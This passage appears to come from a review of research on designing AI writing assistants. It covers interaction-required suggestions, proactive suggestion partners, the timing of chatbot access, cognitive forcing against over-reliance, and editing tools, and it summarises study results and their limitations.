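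Even if unfinished text helps, writers may not choose it. Zhou and Sterman acknowledge that people were less motivated to request the suggestions they thought were worse. Several writers turned to the fluent continuation when they were stuck, and one said they ended up "just leaving it as is". Outside a study, anyone can get fluent text from a chatbot whenever they want.

### Making the writer take part

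*Interaction-Required Suggestions for Control, Ownership, and Awareness in Human-AI Co-Writing* (Arnold and Kim, 2025) leaves the model's text fluent but requires the writer to take part while the model produces it. The paper describes the goal with an "amplification ratio", which is the information in the system's output divided by the information the user puts in. If English carries about one bit per character, as before, picking one of eight 400-character paragraphs has a ratio of about 130, because the writer supplies three bits and gets 400. If she picks every word from three buttons, she supplies up to 1.6 bits for a word of about six characters, counting the space, so the ratio is about 4.

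In their first technique, the writer types the assistant's reply herself, with the help of predicted words. Arnold and Kim illustrate it with an imaginary Wikipedia editor, Alex, who wants a more engaging introduction to the article on the book *Six Thinking Hats*. She sends the request as in any chatbot, but gets an empty text box with prediction buttons like those on a phone. She types "The book" and accepts the title and author from the buttons. The next buttons read "revolutionized", "presents" and "is", and she taps "presents" because it doesn't exaggerate. She dislikes all three of the following suggestions, "a revolutionary", "an innovative" and "a groundbreaking", and realises she hasn't decided what should be engaging about the introduction. So she reads the rest of the article, types "a structured", and finishes the sentence mostly with the buttons.

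The second technique marks places in Alex's own text that she might want to change, but leaves the changes to her. When she hovers over the highlighted word "and", she sees "is". This gives her the idea that the sentence could describe the book, and she writes "describes a process" instead of using the hint. The finished text could still come entirely from the model, but only if she inspected and applied each hint.

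Arnold and Kim have tested the two techniques only informally, on themselves and a few other people. They found that both helped with trimming and clarifying sentences, and that the prediction buttons also helped with drafting from an outline. Neither helped with reorganising a longer text, because both draw attention to small choices.

They also point out that a writer could tap through the predictions without thinking. If she always tapped the first button, she would get roughly what the model would have written on its own, but more slowly. Two of the people Bhat and colleagues interviewed accepted suggestions in much this way.

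A simpler way to make writers contribute is to require a longer prompt. *AnchoredAI* (2025) cites a study by Joshi and Vogel in which longer prompts were associated with a greater sense of personal investment, and *Who Owns the Text?* cites evidence that requiring them partly makes up for lost ownership. A long prompt gives the writer more say over the content, but she could still accept the result without reading it, so greater ownership isn't evidence that she checked it.

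### When and where help appears

A tool can also put its suggestions in comments, which leaves the writer to decide on the wording instead of accepting ready-made text at the cursor. *AnchoredAI* attaches the model's comments to particular places in the text and reports that this improves writers' agency and ownership.

Zhang, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing*, built an editor whose suggestions appear beside the text without the writer asking for them. Writers set up "partners" for jobs such as finding evidence or challenging an argument, and describe when each should step in. When the writer pauses, finishes a sentence or selects some text, a language model checks whether any partner is relevant. If so, a small tag appears in the side panel and fades after 15 seconds. Clicking the tag opens a suggestion phrased as a question, such as how the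 writer might illustrate a claim about athletes' training with an anecdote about Rafael Nadal. The writer can then press "Help Me Write" to have the model add or revise text in the document.

Sixteen employees of a large software company used the editor for a week on writing of their own choice.

| What prompted the suggestion | Ignored | Opened, no text requested | Model then wrote text | Number of suggestions |
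|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause in typing | 64% | 23% | 12% | 660 |
| End of a sentence | 56% | 15% | 29% | 295 |
| Selecting text | 35% | 10% | 54% | 145 |
| All | 58% | 20% | 22% | 1,100 |

People most often ignored the tag and kept typing. That isn't surprising, since tags appeared about once a minute on average, and a writer who pauses may be working out a good sentence rather than stuck. Participants liked being able to ignore the tags so easily, whereas Bhat and colleagues' interviewees found text at the cursor hard to ignore. Putting help to one side therefore seems to protect a writer's train of thought, although these studies didn't compare the two designs directly.

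When people did open a suggestion, they had the model write text in 244 of 459 cases, or 53%, and accepted 84% of what it wrote. So questions meant to prompt thought often led to more model text. Some of this use was probably sensible, since participants said they used the button that generated text when they knew what they wanted to say but couldn't phrase it. They were more reluctant to use it with partners designed to challenge them. One participant thought the tool shouldn't always offer the button, because people would tend to click it every time and limit their own creativity.

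Participants generally preferred questions to instructions because questions left the decision to them. But one pointed out that a question is little use to someone who doesn't know enough to answer it. If a writer has missed a point because she has never heard of it, the tool has to supply it.

On average, participants rated the help 8.1 out of 10. But all of them already used AI for writing at least once a week, and the study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the partners made them think more than they would have with a chatbot or a blank page.

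### Writing first or seeing the model's ideas first

A suggestion may have less influence on someone who has already worked out what she thinks. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, tested this with 393 people. Each person read a set of documents, some more trustworthy than others, and wrote an essay justifying a decision about a civic issue. Some had 10 minutes and others had 30. The researchers randomly assigned people to have a chatbot for the first third of the time, the last third, all of it or none of it.

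People who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays when they had only 10 minutes. With 30 minutes, people who started without it did better, whether or not they got it at the end. Those who had it from the start also remembered less of the documents. The essay scores mainly reflected the arguments people drew from the documents, so polished prose would not have made up for missing evidence.

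People with early access and those with late access had the chatbot for equally long, so the difference between them comes from when they had it. The extra 20 minutes greatly helped people who began alone but did little for those who began with the chatbot. Perhaps an early answer made the problem seem solved, which would fit the earlier argument about defaults and early stopping. People's ratings of their own critical thinking hardly varied between groups, so they may not have noticed the difference.

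These results support writing first only when the writer has time. Someone with ten minutes to answer a complicated letter may do better by asking the model immediately.

In *Timing Matters*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran a smaller experiment that tested only how people come up with ideas. Sixty people had to think of reasons supporting a claim, for example that daytime sleepiness raises the risk of certain health conditions. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, and the other half had to write at least three ideas of their own first.

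| Average result | GPT-4 from the start | Own ideas first |
|---|---|---|
| Number of ideas | 3.9 | 5.6 |
| Overlap with GPT-4's ideas | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Sense of autonomy (7-point scale) | 3.4 | 4.4 |
| Ownership (7-point scale) | 4.0 | 5.0 |

The difference in the number of ideas could be chance (p = 0.063), and the variety of each person's ideas didn't differ reliably. The other three differences were reliable, but the design made some of them likely. People in the second group had written three ideas before they saw any from GPT-4, and those three would make up more than half of an average list. It's not surprising that their lists overlapped less with the model's, or that they felt more of the ideas were theirs. To find out whether thinking first changes how people use a model afterwards, researchers would have to compare only the ideas people added once they had access.

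People who used GPT-4 from the start became less confident in their creative ability during the task (from 5.1 to 4.6 on a seven-point scale), while the other group's confidence barely changed. One participant said the AI's speed made it feel as if there was no point in putting in the thought or work.

### Unlocking the model

A writer can wait out a fixed delay without thinking about the task. Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026), in *Who Thinks First?*, instead built a chatbot that produces text only after the writer's essay contains a position and at least one supporting claim. Until then, it acts as a tutor. Software checks the essay for both parts, and a circle fills up as the writer adds them. Once both are present, the writer can switch to an ordinary chatbot that will write text on request.

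In the experiment, 398 participants each wrote at least 200 words on the four-day workweek, using four summaries of evidence. One group had no AI, and another had an ordinary chatbot throughout. A third group started with a tutor and had to unlock the chatbot. A fourth group also started with the tutor, but each member was paired with someone in the third group and got the chatbot at the point when that person had unlocked it, regardless of what they had written themselves. Everyone then looked for errors in eight short AI-written passages about the same evidence, without AI help.

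People who had to unlock the chatbot spent longer writing and reported more effort than those who had the ordinary chatbot throughout, but they finished checking the passages faster. Total time didn't differ reliably between the groups. People who had to unlock the chatbot also sent more prompts than either of the other groups with AI. They may have checked faster because they had spent longer with the evidence while writing. If so, the lock moved some of the work from checking to writing without adding much overall.

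The lock may not explain these differences. The third group also started with a tutor, which the people with the ordinary chatbot never had, and a tutor that withholds answers could easily lead people to send more prompts. The fourth group controls for this because it had the same tutor and the same delay. People who had to earn access still sent more prompts than this group and checked faster. They were about as accurate at spotting errors and better at classifying them. But the researchers recruited the fourth group later and separately, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

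The requirement is also easy to meet. A writer could unlock the chatbot with one sentence that contains a position and a reason, such as "A four-day week is a good idea because people would be less tired," and then have it write the rest. The later test measured how well people checked other passages, but it did not measure how critically they had treated the chatbot's help with their own essays.

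In *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior* (2026), most participants began writing on their own before asking for help, and most of those with access to a model used it in the last part of the process. Six people with a limited number of prompts alternated between writing and prompting until they had no prompts left. A lock that delays access to the chatbot would change little for writers like these. It would matter more for people who open the chatbot first, who are also the most likely to resent it.

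Writers don't always prefer the kind of help that these experiments support. According to the review in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), writers are generally more willing to accept AI help early than late, when they care most about controlling the style. But the review also cites evidence that this varies with the kind of writing. Writers tend to resist help with planning and accept help with wording when content matters most, and to do the reverse when voice matters most. The first pattern is closer to what Zhi and colleagues' results support. A novelist who takes the plot from a model and writes every sentence herself may feel that the book is hers, even though she gave up some of the choices that shape it most.

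### Making people stop and think

Doctors sometimes use a checklist or deliberately pause before settling on a diagnosis. Researchers call such steps cognitive forcing, because they require people to think before acting on a first impression. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested whether cognitive forcing would make people more critical of AI advice.

The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals. They had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with something that had less but tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its advice and an explanation immediately. Others had to click to see the advice, make their own choice first, or wait 30 seconds. The table combines these three forcing designs, which didn't differ reliably.

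| Choosing the ingredient to remove when the AI was wrong | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI's advice | 64% | 48% | – |
| Chose correctly | 8% | 27% | 49% |

Forcing people to think helped, but they still did much worse than people who never saw the bad advice. It also did not reliably change how often people followed the AI's wrong advice on the whole decision, including the replacement. Across all meals, with good or bad advice, people with cognitive forcing made the best overall choice 33% of the time, compared with 35% for those who saw the advice immediately. They probably also rejected some good advice, which cancelled out the benefit of resisting wrong advice.

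Participants found the forcing designs more complex, but their average rating for wanting to use the system often was only slightly lower, at 3.6 out of 5 compared with 3.8 for the other designs, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants who liked or trusted a system more also tended to do worse when its advice was wrong, so popularity is a poor guide to whether a design works.

The benefits may also depend on the person. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy mentally demanding tasks went from getting the whole decision right 2% of the time to 11%, while others went from 3% to 6%, an increase that could be chance. A tool that makes everyone stop and think might therefore be most helpful to people who were already inclined to do so, although both groups improved by similar amounts at choosing the ingredient to remove.

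Unlike an essay, the meal task had a best answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) used longer texts, including an essay, a summary of product reviews and a tidied version of council minutes. For each task, 214 participants saw GPT-4o's plan and the draft it had written from that plan. The researchers planted an error, such as a missing step, in three of the five plans and made sure it carried over into the draft.

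Before giving their final verdict on each draft, one group of participants had to say what the model had assumed in one step of its plan. A second group had to pick the most important step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed".

People who answered the question about assumptions accepted faulty drafts least often, and people who answered the what-if question accepted them most often. The assumptions group differed statistically reliably only from the what-if group. None of the questions reliably reduced over-reliance compared with clicking "Proceed". This result is weaker than the paper's summary suggests in stating that the assumptions question "most effectively reduced overreliance".

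In the unadjusted figures, people who answered the assumptions question judged drafts correctly more often than those who clicked "Proceed". But in a second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, their odds of judging a draft correctly were 0.45 times those of the "Proceed" group. If 60% of the "Proceed" group were right, about 40% of the assumptions group would be. The same analysis also makes drafts with planted errors look easier to judge, although people were actually less accurate on them. A possible explanation is that the analysis accidentally predicted wrong answers instead of right ones, in which case the question helped. Until someone resolves this, the experiment is poor evidence that these questions either help or harm.

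Participants who answered both questions rated them more helpful than those who answered only one did, but they were not reliably better at finding errors. In separate interviews with 12 people, six preferred the assumptions question, four preferred the what-if question and one preferred neither. One person described the assumptions question as "more annoying than helpful" when the plan was already clear, and another said the what-if question interrupted their thinking.

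Some forms of friction make passive use harder without giving people a reason to think. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) disabled copying and pasting in an online survey of 51 crowd workers. This may have reduced the use of language models, but some answers still looked machine-written, and some people apparently gave poor answers of their own. Axon's planted sentences about squirrels have a similar weakness. Feedback such as Welzel and Vincent's similarity bars is less intrusive, but writers can ignore it.

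### Making editing easier

Reynolds and McDonell also proposed making the model's text easier to change, which is the remedy that follows most directly from the 2021 claim. Later experiments show that better tools can make editing faster and less tiring, but they provide little evidence on whether people then rewrite more or rely on the model less.

*DirectGPT* (2023) uses direct manipulation, which means acting on something on the screen instead of describing it in words. To change "orange" to "apple", a writer could point to the word without explaining which sentence she means. The software also turns earlier prompts into reusable commands. In tasks that involved editing text, code and images, participants using DirectGPT wrote half as many prompts as those using ChatGPT, were 50% faster and succeeded 25% more often. They preferred the new controls for specific, local changes.

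Such a saving could change what some writers do. In the earlier arithmetic, editing a failed draft took 40 seconds, and generating and reading a new one took 9. A writer who accepts four drafts in ten needs 22.5 seconds on average to get an acceptable one by regenerating, so she would regenerate rather than edit. If a better tool halved the editing time to 20 seconds, she would edit instead. A writer who accepts half of all drafts would still regenerate, because that takes only 18 seconds on average.

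But the participants had editing tasks to complete, so their speed can't show whether they would have bothered to edit a draft that was good enough. And although a writer who points to a paragraph and asks for a gentler tone has more precise control than she would in a chat window, the model still does the rewriting.

*ABScribe* (2023) makes it easier to keep and compare different versions of a passage. It keeps the versions in the same place in the document, and the writer switches between them by hovering over a small toolbar. It also turns prompts into reusable buttons. In a study with 12 writers, participants reported a workload 1.2 standard deviations lower than with a common way of working, and they thought much better of the revision process. These differences are large, but 12 writers are too few to measure them precisely.

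A tool like this makes both choosing and rewriting easier, which could have opposite effects on how active the writer is. With more phrases to choose from, people in Buschek and colleagues' experiment changed a smaller share of those they accepted. A writer with five versions of a paragraph may likewise find one she can keep unchanged, or she may combine the best opening with the best argument from another version. Workload ratings can't show which of these she did.

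Easier editing could also make people less cautious about accepting text, as some of Bhat and colleagues' interviewees described. An experiment should therefore record how many suggestions people accept as well as how much they change each one. Suppose that people with a clumsy editor accept four paragraphs and rewrite a quarter of the words, while people with a better one accept eight and rewrite half. The second group would rewrite four times as much text but still keep more of the model's words, four paragraphs' worth instead of three.
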